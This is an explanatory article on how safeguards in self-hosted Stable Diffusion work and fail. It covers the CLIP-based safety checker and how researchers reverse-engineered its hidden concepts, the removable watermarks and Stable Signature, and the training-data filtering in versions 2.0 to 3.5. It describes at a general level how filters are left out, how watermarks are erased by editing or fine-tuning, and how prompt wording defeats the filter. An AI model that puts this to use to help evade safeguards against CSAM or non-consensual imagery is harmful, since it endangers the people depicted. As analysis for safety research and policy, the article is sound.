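# Circumvention of Safeguards in Self-Hosted Stable Diffusion

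## How a self-hosted image generator works and where its safeguards sit

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI developed the first version with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway, and released it publicly in August 2022. Commercial generators of the time, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on their owners' servers, but Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can therefore self-host the model, running it on a machine they control without going through a provider, and can also modify it.

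Developers and outside researchers have built safeguards against unwanted pictures from image-generation models. The gravest cases are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated material, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Some safeguards check or mark the finished picture, some alter the trained model, and some remove images from the training data before training. How much of this protection still works once users have the model's weights depends largely on where in the system each safeguard sits.

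### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to predict the random noise that software has added to images. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the noise the network predicts, a little at a time.

Running diffusion on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest pixel-based models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre graphics processor, and estimated that producing 50,000 sample images took about five days on a newer one. They reduced the computation by training in two stages, an approach Stable Diffusion uses. They first trained an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image and another (the decoder) restores it with little visible loss.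 They then trained the diffusion model only on the compressed versions, in what researchers call the latent space. The autoencoder handles fine texture, and the diffusion model learns what goes where in a scene.

*Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers* describes the fixed order in which an early version of Stable Diffusion processes a request. It is published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains Diffusers, a widely used library for running them. Software first splits the prompt into short pieces of text, and a text encoder turns these into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software then generates a grid of random noise with one eighth the height and width of the picture. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the grid is 64 by 64, so there are 4,096 positions to process instead of 262,144.

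Most of the computation then happens in a loop. A network called a U-Net takes the noisy grid and predicts the noise in it. A scheduler, a fixed procedure with no learned weights, uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner grid, which goes back into the U-Net. After a set number of steps, the decoder converts the grid into a full-size picture in a single pass.

The prompt influences every one of those steps. Rombach and colleagues fed the text into the U-Net's inner layers through cross-attention, a mechanism in which each position in the image grid scores each piece of the text for relevance and takes in a weighted mixture of them. They trained the network to minimise

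$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the software added, $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. The loss is the average squared difference between the added and predicted noise. Nothing in this objective separates acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones. The network learns whatever connects captions to images in its training set.

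Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, has a larger U-Net and two text encoders. Version 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These later versions still encode the text, then denoise in the compressed space, then decode. No viewable picture exists until the decoder has run, so a safety check that inspects finished pictures can only come at the end.

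### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained this way follows the prompt only loosely. The standard correction is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) to replace a technique that needed a separate image classifier trained on noisy images. They trained a single network to predict both with and without the condition (here, the prompt) by blanking the condition at random in some training examples. Stable Diffusion's developers randomly blanked 10% of the captions in the final rounds of training.

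At each denoising step the software asks the network for both predictions and combines them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

The symbol $c$ stands for the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. The model starts with the prediction for the empty prompt and adds $s$ times the shift that the prompt causes. If the network predicts 0.2 at one position without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 0 gives 0.2, and the prompt has no effect. A scale of 1 gives 0.5, the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well above both predictions. According to *Generative Models* (2026), a scale above 1 also moves the model actively away from the unguided prediction. The pictures then match their prompts better and resemble one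 another more.

Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, which is equivalent when $s = 1 + w$. Papers on safety use both forms, so a strength of zero can mean either that the prompt is ignored ($s = 0$) or that no extra guidance is applied ($w = 0$).

The empty prompt in the formula can give way to a second, real one. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) states this version as

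$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon^{+} + \phi\,(\epsilon^{+} - \epsilon^{-})$$

where $\epsilon^{+}$ is the prediction for what the user wants, $\epsilon^{-}$ the prediction for what the user does not want, and $\phi$ the strength. Each step now moves towards the first and away from the second. Users know this as the negative prompt and commonly use it against malformed hands. A developer can turn the same term to safety by putting a forbidden subject in the negative position. The network only supplies the two predictions, though. The surrounding software does the subtraction, and on a self-hosted machine the user chooses that software.

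### The 2022 release and the tools that followed

Stability AI opened access in two stages. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers on request and credited the work to a team led by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had the code by mid-August, and that the model lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures or content deemed too toxic.

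The public release followed on August 22, 2022. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported that day that the code and weights were both available and that the model would run on most recent consumer hardware. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the requirement at 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, which a gaming computer could provide.

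That announcement also describes the licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which permits commercial and non-commercial use and makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. A safety classifier, which the research release lacked, was "included by default in the overall software package" alongside the model. The company said the classifier was meant to remove outputs that the user might not want, and that users could readily adjust its parameters. By that description, it works like a search engine's content setting and does not protect other people from the user.

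At first, users ran the model by typing commands. On the day of the public release, a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 put a browser interface on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and it quickly became one of the most popular ways to run the model at home. It let users set the model's parameters with on-screen controls and supported many extensions. ComfyUI followed in January 2023. Its users place boxes on a canvas and draw lines connecting the outputs of some to the inputs of others. Each box has one function, such as loading a model, encoding text, running the denoising loop or decoding the result. Users can save the finished graph, called a workflow, to a file for others to reuse. Volunteers write extensions that add more boxes.

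In such a workflow tool, the graph is the program, so a box runs only if the user has placed and connected it. An image filter is therefore an optional component between the decoder and the saved file, like a box that enlarges the picture. ComfyUI's graph was designed to give artists the control they wanted over each stage, not to get around safety checks. Hugging Face's own library is also modular. The company describes diffusion systems as typically made up of several components, including the text encoder, the U-Net and the scheduler, and counts more than 10,000 compatible pipelines on its site.

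### Fine-tuning and adapters

Users can change the model as well as the software around it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as pictures in one drawing style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new model as large as the old one. It also takes a lot of memory. One early full fine-tune of Stable Diffusion on anime images needed at least 30 gigabytes of graphics card memory, when typical consumer cards had about 12.

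Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removed much of that barrier. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. Much of a neural network consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Where the original model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted model computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$, so it can adjust every entry, but the changes are limited to $r$ directions, where $r$, called the rank, is the small width of $B$. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task requires only a few such directions. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

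*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which uses a rank of 8, gives the number of trainable values as the rank times the sum of the matrix's height and width. A 768 by 768 matrix therefore needs 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 trainable values, while the full matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824, or 48 times as many. The reduction is even greater in a very large model. Hu and colleagues cut the file for an adapted version of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using a rank of 4 and adapting only some of the matrices.

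Their experiments covered only language models, but they argued that the principle holds for any layer of this kind, and Stable Diffusion users adopted the method widely. An adapter is a small file that is easy to share. The recipient can load it alongside the base model, swap it for another, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ and save the result as a single file. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing supply of ready-made adapters on the hosting sites Civitai and Hugging Face, so users who want a modified model often don't need to train an adapter themselves.

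Textual inversion is a lighter technique that leaves the network's weights unchanged. It uses a handful of example images to add a new word to the text encoder's vocabulary, and the model then draws what those images show whenever the word appears in a prompt.

All of this has ordinary uses, from medical imaging to keeping a comic character consistent. It also means that a developer's safety edit and a stranger's adapter both work by changing the model's matrices, and no number in the file is marked as fixed.

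### Around the weights, in the weights, in the data

The image filter and the watermark are separate from the weights. They are ordinary programs that act on the picture after the decoder has finished. Guidance that uses a forbidden subject as the negative prompt is also separate from the weights, because the sampling software carries it out. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the Diffusers library implements the safety checker. The weights contain no part of it, so a different program that loads the same weights may or may not include a filter.

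Concept erasure builds the safeguard into the model file. A developer edits the trained weights so that the model stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style. The edit is present in every copy and works in any software, which is a clear advantage over a filter. However, users can edit the weights further. A later fine-tune or adapter may bring the concept back, sometimes unintentionally, so researchers test erased models for its return. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it withstands deliberate changes of this kind.

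Developers add erasure and filters after training. Training-data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes unwanted images from the training set so that the model does not learn from them. If the model never learned a concept, the user cannot restore it by disabling a filter or reversing an edit. The user can still supply the missing images and train the model on them, but this takes more effort than leaving out a filter. A developer who discovers a gap in the filtering after training may have to train the model again. Training the original Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time and cost about $600,000.

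### When the user is also the operator

The term "jailbreaking" fits hosted services, though public discussion often applies it to every defeat of an AI safeguard. On a hosted service, a user sends a prompt to a company's server and receives an image if the company's checks allow it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model or a check fails to detect what the user wants. Even when a jailbreak succeeds, the provider still runs every component, so it can log the request, close the account and fix the weakness for all users at once.

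A user who runs Stable Diffusion on their own machine does not need to deceive anyone to get past its safeguards, because the person who might misuse the model also decides which checks run. A safeguard around the weights therefore works only if that person cooperates. This depends less on the model than on who runs it. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion through its own online service, DreamStudio, as well as for download, and a provider in that position can enforce its checks even if users can change the same checks on their own computers.

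*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the fullest general account of the difficulty. It covers all kinds of open-weight models, meaning models whose weights are published for download, though most of its evidence comes from language models. The structural reasons it gives also apply to image generators because they follow from the user having the model file.

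Developers commonly add filters outside the model to check its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues consider these filters valuable to release along with the weights, but trivial for anyone with access to the model to disable. They even leave output filters out of their list of safeguards distinctly relevant to open models.

Both open and closed models can be jailbroken, but users can also alter the weights of open ones. Even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe when its developer released it. Some researchers argue that a user with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim of tamper resistance is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious. Several of the experiments they cite attacked closed models through services that let customers fine-tune on the provider's servers, but in those cases the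 provider could still inspect the training data or withdraw the service.

Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can stop hosting a model and make it much harder to find, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. When a safer version of Stable Diffusion is released, users can therefore still choose the older ones.

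Finally, no one can monitor use centrally. A provider can verify its customers, look for patterns of abuse and enforce its rules, but a picture made at home never passes through a company's server. Repeated modification also makes it harder to decide who is accountable, since people in several countries may have altered a model before anyone misuses it. Without usage records, researchers struggle to tell how far a model has spread, what people do with it, or where an intervention would help. Casper and colleagues therefore leave open how much risk open-weight models add beyond what closed ones already pose, and they count wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits of openness.

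Casper and colleagues also checked what developers disclose. For Stable Diffusion 1.x they found no mention of any of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for: safety-minded data curation, tamper-resistant training, tests under tampering, staged release, and methods for tracing a model's origin. They warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. The document they examined was also the 2021 research paper, written months before Stability AI prepared the public release. The company did stage that release, giving researchers access before the public. The missing disclosures are therefore better evidence of how little a research paper of that period covered safety than of what Stability AI did in August 2022.

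## The image filter and the watermark shipped with Stable Diffusion

The scripts released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 contained two safeguards. An image filter, called the safety checker in the code, inspected each finished picture and blacked out those it flagged. A second program added an invisible watermark to the pixels so that suitable software could later identify the picture as machine-generated.

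Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the filter entered the public code three days before the public release. It came with almost no documentation, so they worked out what it did from the source code of version 1.4 and then looked for its failures.

### How the filter works

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. Training moves the vector of a picture closer to the vector of its caption, so the vector for the word "dog" ends up nearer to the vectors of dog photographs than to those of bridge photographs. A developer can therefore search pictures for a subject by writing its name, without collecting examples or training a new classifier.

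Once Stable Diffusion's decoder has produced a picture, CLIP's image network converts it into a vector of 768 numbers. The filter compares this vector with 17 stored ones, which the developers had computed in advance from words and short phrases for things they wanted to block. The comparison uses cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

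The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score, which is 0 when they are at right angles. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the score is 0.96.

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold $t_i$. The software blacks out the picture if

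$$\cos(v, c_i) > t_i - a \quad \text{for at least one } i \text{ from 1 to 17}$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally zero. It becomes 0.01 if the picture is also close enough to any of three other vectors, labeled "special care" concepts in the code, that represent depictions of children. Subtracting 0.01 lowers all 17 thresholds, so the filter blocks more readily.

Suppose a picture scores 0.195 against a blocked concept whose threshold is 0.20, and its scores against the other blocked concepts are far below their thresholds. If the picture matches no special-care concept, the user sees it. If it does match one, the threshold drops to 0.19 and the user gets a black image. These numbers are invented but realistic in size, since CLIP gives low similarities even when a phrase describes a picture well, and the real thresholds ran from 0.18 to 0.22.

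One match is enough to block a picture, however low its other scores are. The filter receives only the picture, not the prompt, and has no information about who appears in it or whether that person consented. Lack of consent is what defines non-consensual intimate imagery, so the filter can catch such a picture only because it is sexual. Rando and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion placed no limits on realistic pictures of real people.

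### What it covered and what it blocked by mistake

The developers published the 17 concepts as vectors, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues tested candidate words against these vectors, recovering 15 of the concepts exactly and finding close matches for the other two. After their paper appeared, they learned that the list of words was in an obscure repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that compiled the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The list confirmed their results, but it contained five special-care concepts, while the filter used three. The researchers could not explain the difference.

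All 17 concepts referred to nudity or sex, and none to violence or gore. In the paper's tests, the filter did not stop any violent pictures. It let through even those of children, because a special-care match tightens only the thresholds for the sexual concepts. The paper also reports that the wording of a prompt could defeat the filter even on sexual content.

The filter also blocked harmless images. When the prompt asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when his name was replaced with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the filter's general concepts for unsuitable material, and any filter built on CLIP in this way inherits such associations. Some abstract images with no recognisable subject also matched both a special-care concept and a sexual one.

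The paper does not present these tests as a systematic evaluation, and fifteen pictures of one politician are not enough to estimate a general rate of false alarms. The finding about coverage is much firmer because it follows from the list itself. All 17 concepts are sexual, so changing the thresholds would not make the filter cover violence.

### Why the developers hid the list

Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the people who had integrated the model at Hugging Face. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to minimise users' exposure to explicit content.

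The model's documentation gives a different reason for hiding the concepts. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, Hugging Face contributor natolambert wrote a short description of the filter, which says the developers hid them "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The maintainers accepted the text. In the discussion below the proposal, another user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, since some people would want to be sure that it blocked certain things and others would want to know if it hid too much. The filter's own page, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* by CompVis, the research group at LMU Munich, has "More information needed" in place of the description, developer and licence.

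Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users a list of explicit words was a valid aim, but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it. Developers who built products on Stable Diffusion could not tell what the filter did not check for, so they had no reason to add a check for violence. A hidden list could also conceal censorship. Citing the long-standing computer security principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design, the researchers asked developers to document their filters, publish known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones. Rando and colleagues also criticized OpenAI for not disclosing exactly what DALL-E 2 blocked. They thought curating the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

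Keeping the filter's words secret was a weak defence against reverse-engineering from the start. Storing a word as a vector is like storing a password in scrambled form, which protects it only if nobody can guess the original. A filter of this kind has few likely words, and anyone can test guesses with CLIP, which is public. The secrecy mostly disadvantaged people who wanted the filter to work, because they had to rely on it without knowing what it checked.

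### More accurate classifiers

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of mistake. Researchers measure progress by recall, the share of harmful items a classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the classifier flags.

In *DiffGuard*, an early attempt to check the prompt instead of the picture, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained language models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe before image generation. They used about 250,000 prompts, 40% of them unsafe, and their smallest model had only 67 million parameters. Reading a short text takes much less computation than analysing an image, and the same filter can also be used with a video generator. On a collection of prompts from earlier research, they reported a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 for DiffGuard, compared with 0.59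 and 0.52 for Stable Diffusion's own filter.

The gap is large, but the comparison is not quite fair. El Khader and colleagues took the older filter's figures from a 2023 study of image classifiers. DiffGuard judged only prompts, and a violent prompt does not always produce a violent picture. The collection included violent, hateful and disturbing material, which the older filter was not built to detect. The researchers' results also depended on how they prepared the text. The smallest model wrongly flagged 10.1% of safe prompts when they standardised capitals and punctuation first, and 29.7% when they skipped that step.

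The older filter's false alarms would matter more in everyday use than its precision of 0.59 suggests. That precision and the reported accuracy of 0.75 imply that about 30% of the test items were unsafe and that the filter flagged about 15% of the safe ones. If only 1% of 10,000 pictures were unsafe, a filter with the same error rates would correctly block 52 of the 100 unsafe pictures and wrongly block nearly 1,500 of the 9,900 safe ones. The real false positive rate is probably lower for landscapes and cartoons, since many of the test prompts came from toxic forum posts. Still, when unsafe pictures are rare, most of what a filter blocks will be harmless unless its false positive rate is very low.

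A broader test, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), ran eight classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's filter, on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures. Half came from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated images. The labels used 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy, ranging from hate and violence to spam. Most of the conventional classifiers covered only a few of these categories. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

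Classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on AI-generated pictures, which often showed unsafe content in an artistic style or combined several images in a grid. This matters for an image generator's filter, which checks only AI-generated pictures. GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and text, performed best but missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Because GPT-4V was not open, Qu and colleagues built an alternative by fine-tuning LLaVA, a similar open model, with a LoRA adapter.

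People do not fully agree on what is unsafe, which limits how well any classifier can score. Agreement among the UnsafeBench annotators was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

By 2025 researchers were increasingly turning to language models that can process images. *T2ISafety* (2025) described classifiers based on CLIP, the approach behind Stable Diffusion's filter, as limited in accuracy and poor at detecting subtler problems such as bias. It considered the newer models more promising but still in need of work on accuracy and stability.

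More recently, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the original filter and two other classifiers on 400 generated pictures, which two people had labeled as safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the agreed labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a 2023 classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service, on 89.2%. Part of the gap again comes from coverage, since "unsafe" here included violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as well as sexual ones.

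Leng and colleagues also passed the output of several generators through a ready-made detector and counted the unsafe pictures that remained. On one set of detailed prompts written to elicit unsafe content, the detector reduced the unsafe share for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 28% to 19%. They used the Moderation API to classify pictures as unsafe, so its errors affect those percentages, but the detector clearly let most of the unsafe pictures through.

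Newer detectors are available to anyone who wants a better filter. *FVH-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators for more than overtly harmful pictures, evaluates five of them: Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard, ImageGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral. Llama Guard 4 can use the prompt as context when it checks a picture, whereas the other four, like Stable Diffusion's filter, check only the picture.

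The better classifiers are less practical for someone generating images on a home computer. The version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 2, so checking an image can take more memory than generating it. The Moderation API avoids that problem by running on OpenAI's servers, but a user would have to send OpenAI every picture to be checked.

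### A separate component on the user's machine

Despite this progress, the user of a self-hosted machine still decides whether the filter runs. natolambert's description on the model's page presents the filter as part of the model's "intended use", but that only expresses the developers' wishes. To measure the models themselves, Leng and colleagues ran all seven generators in their study without external safety mechanisms, and the models worked just the same.

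A simple product separates the two problems. Let $r$ be the filter's recall and $q$ the share of harmful pictures made on systems where the filter runs. The share of harmful pictures that it blocks is then

$$q \times r$$

If the filter runs on every harmful picture, raising its recall from 0.52 to 0.95 raises the share it blocks from 52% to 95%. If it runs on only a tenth of them, the same improvement raises the blocked share from about 5% to under 10%. For a person who has chosen software without a filter, $q$ is zero and recall makes no difference. The same limits apply to DiffGuard, which acts before generation but is also a separate program.

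Accuracy still matters to those who want the filter to run, such as schools, companies that offer customers an image tool, and people who would rather not see explicit pictures by accident. With such users in mind, Rando and colleagues concluded that the original filter was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards. False alarms may also affect $q$, because a filter that often blocks harmless pictures gives people with no bad intentions a reason to prefer software without one. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

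### The watermark in the released scripts

The original scripts and those for Stable Diffusion 2 added the watermark to each finished picture. The method slightly alters the picture's frequency components, which are its coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. A decoding program can later read a string of bits from the picture and compare it with the expected one.

A platform that checks for the watermark has to allow for some wrong bits without flagging ordinary photographs. Suppose the string has 48 bits. An unmarked picture produces essentially random bits, so about 24 of them will match by luck. If the platform requires at least $\tau$ matches, the probability of wrongly flagging an unmarked picture is

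$$\sum_{m=\tau}^{48} \binom{48}{m} \frac{1}{2^{48}}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $m$ matches in 48 coin flips. For $\tau = 41$ the total is about 3 in 10 million, low enough for a large website to use.

Ordinary editing could erase the released watermark, even when nobody intended to remove it. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the method with 48-bit strings, in which 86% of the bits, or about 41 of 48, were read correctly from unedited pictures. Accuracy fell to 52% after a heavy crop and 51% after a change in brightness, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

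Like the filter, the watermark was optional on a self-hosted machine. Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, named Stable Diffusion as an example of an open release whose watermark was easy to leave out.

Platforms can look for other signs that a picture is artificial, but these methods have been much less reliable. The best one that Fernandez and colleagues knew of in 2023 found half of all generated pictures while wrongly flagging about 1 in 100 real ones. They calculated that, at this rate, a platform receiving a billion pictures a day would wrongly flag 10 million. More recently, Leng and colleagues tested four detectors and found that pictures from newer multimodal models were harder to identify than those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Retraining a detector on one model's pictures did little to improve its detection of another's.

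### Stable Signature

Fernandez and colleagues wanted a watermark that would not depend on an extra program. Their method, Stable Signature, trains the mark into the model's decoder. Every picture has to pass through a decoder, so any software that loads the marked decoder produces marked pictures.

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained one network to hide a string of bits in a picture and another, the extractor, to read it back. They cropped, compressed and otherwise altered the pictures during training so that the extractor would learn to read the bits despite such changes. They then discarded the first network and kept the extractor.

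In the second stage they chose one fixed string, the signature, and fine-tuned Stable Signature's decoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_m$ measures how far the bits the extractor reads differ from the signature, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures the visible difference between the new decoder's picture and the original decoder's. A larger weight $\lambda$ keeps the picture closer to the original but makes the mark less robust. Fine-tuning changed only the decoder and took about a minute on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned decoder places the mark in textured areas, where people rarely notice small changes, and not in plain backgrounds.

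The researchers tested this on their own model, which resembles Stable Diffusion. With a threshold strict enough to flag only one unmarked picture in a billion, they detected 99% of unedited watermarked pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area. They detected 65% after cropping, colour changes and compression combined. The extractor read 95% of the bits correctly after the crop to a tenth, compared with 52% for the watermark that came with Stable Diffusion.

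They also proposed giving each customer a copy of the model with a different signature, so that a provider could trace a picture to the customer who made it. In a test that they extrapolated to 100,000 copies, they identified the right copy for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of heavily edited ones. This suits a company that supplies its model to known customers. A public download gives everyone the same file, so its signature can show which model made a picture but not who ran it. The method doesn't mark pictures from models already in circulation, and Stable Diffusion's decoders had been public without such a signature since 2022.

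The extractor has to remain private. Fernandez and colleagues showed that someone who obtained it could erase marks with less damage to the picture, or add a signature to a picture the model never made. A developer who wants the public to be able to check pictures must therefore offer the check as a service instead of releasing the extractor, even though users can run the model itself without a provider.

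Putting the watermark in the weights also makes it vulnerable to changes in the weights. Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove it by training the decoder further, but found this difficult without visibly damaging the pictures. The following year, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that fine-tuning could remove the watermark while preserving image quality. Stable Signature is still harder to remove than the original watermark, because a user must retrain part of the model rather than just run different software. But a platform that finds no signature in a picture cannot conclude that it is a photograph, or even that the watermarked model did not generate it.

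## Filtering the training data

Training-data filtering, unlike the image filter and the watermark, takes place before there is a model. The developer runs a classifier over the training images, and the classifier gives each one a score for how likely it is to be unsuitable. Software discards every image that scores above a chosen cut-off, and the developer trains the model on the rest. If $D$ is the original collection, $u(x)$ the score of image $x$ and $\tau$ the cut-off, the model learns from

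$$D' = \{x \in D : u(x) \le \tau\}$$

A lower cut-off is stricter. Suppose a beach photograph scores 0.3 on a scale where 0 means almost certainly harmless and 1 almost certainly pornographic. A cut-off of 0.1 removes it, and a cut-off of 0.98 keeps it.

Users receive only the resulting weights, so they have no filter to switch off. The classifier's mistakes still affect those weights, because the training data includes any explicit images it missed and lacks the harmless images it wrongly removed.

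### Versions 1 to 2.1

LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, lists more than five billion links to images on the web, together with their captions. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes how LAION tried to remove illegal content by comparing images with records of known CSAM and searching for keywords. LAION also scored the images for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, and developers could use these scores to filter further.

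The developers of version 1 chose their images mainly for quality. CompVis lists the training data for versions 1.1 to 1.4: images with English captions, then high-resolution images, then images with a high aesthetic score, an automatic estimate of how attractive people would find a picture. The list gives no cut-off for sexual content. The developers warned that the data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms.

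Version 2.0 followed in November 2022, three months after the first public release. Its developers trained its U-Net from scratch instead of starting from version 1's weights. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, they filtered explicit pornographic material out of LAION-5B using LAION's classifier with a cut-off of 0.1, which the card calls "conservative".

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave child protection as the reason for removing sexual content from the training data. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

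Some users accused the company of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. They also complained that adding a well-known artist's name to a prompt no longer produced that artist's style, and some suspected that Stability AI had removed artists' work. Mostaque denied this. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, trained on LAION's data instead of OpenAI's, and he said that LAION's data contained far fewer artists and celebrities. The filter therefore probably did not cause every change that users disliked.

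Filtering the training data made the model worse at drawing people, including clothed ones, as Stability AI acknowledged within weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company wrote that the new data had improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The classifier had wrongly flagged many harmless pictures of people, which left the model with fewer to learn from.

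Version 2.1 loosened the filter to a cut-off of 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The developers trained version 2.0, which they had built in 1.4 million steps, for another 220,000 steps. For the higher-resolution model, they ran 55,000 more steps with the strict cut-off and then 155,000 with the loose one. Stability AI said version 2.1 produced better anatomy and hands. The loosened filter later became an issue in a lawsuit.

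Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 readmitted every image that the classifier scored between those values. Stability AI maintained that the new setting still removed adult content and mainly reduced false positives. The amount of explicit material readmitted cannot be determined from the cut-offs alone, because it depends on how many images scored in that range and what they showed. Models trained under both settings could still produce sexually explicit images. Creţu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which researchers obtained such images from version 2 models.

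### Versions 3 and 3.5

Stability AI has published less about its later filters. The model card for version 3, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, describes the training data as synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". The company first trained the model on 1 billion images, then fine-tuned it on 30 million chosen for visual quality and 3 million showing which images people preferred. The card doesn't name a classifier or give a cut-off. Stability AI warns in it that the filtering does not guarantee the removal of all harmful content, and advises developers to add their own safeguards.

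Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* describes the data in almost the same way. NVIDIA's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* page lists the training data's collection method, labelling method and size as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can therefore compare the filters of versions 2.0 and 2.1, but cannot tell whether the filter for version 3.5 was stricter than either.

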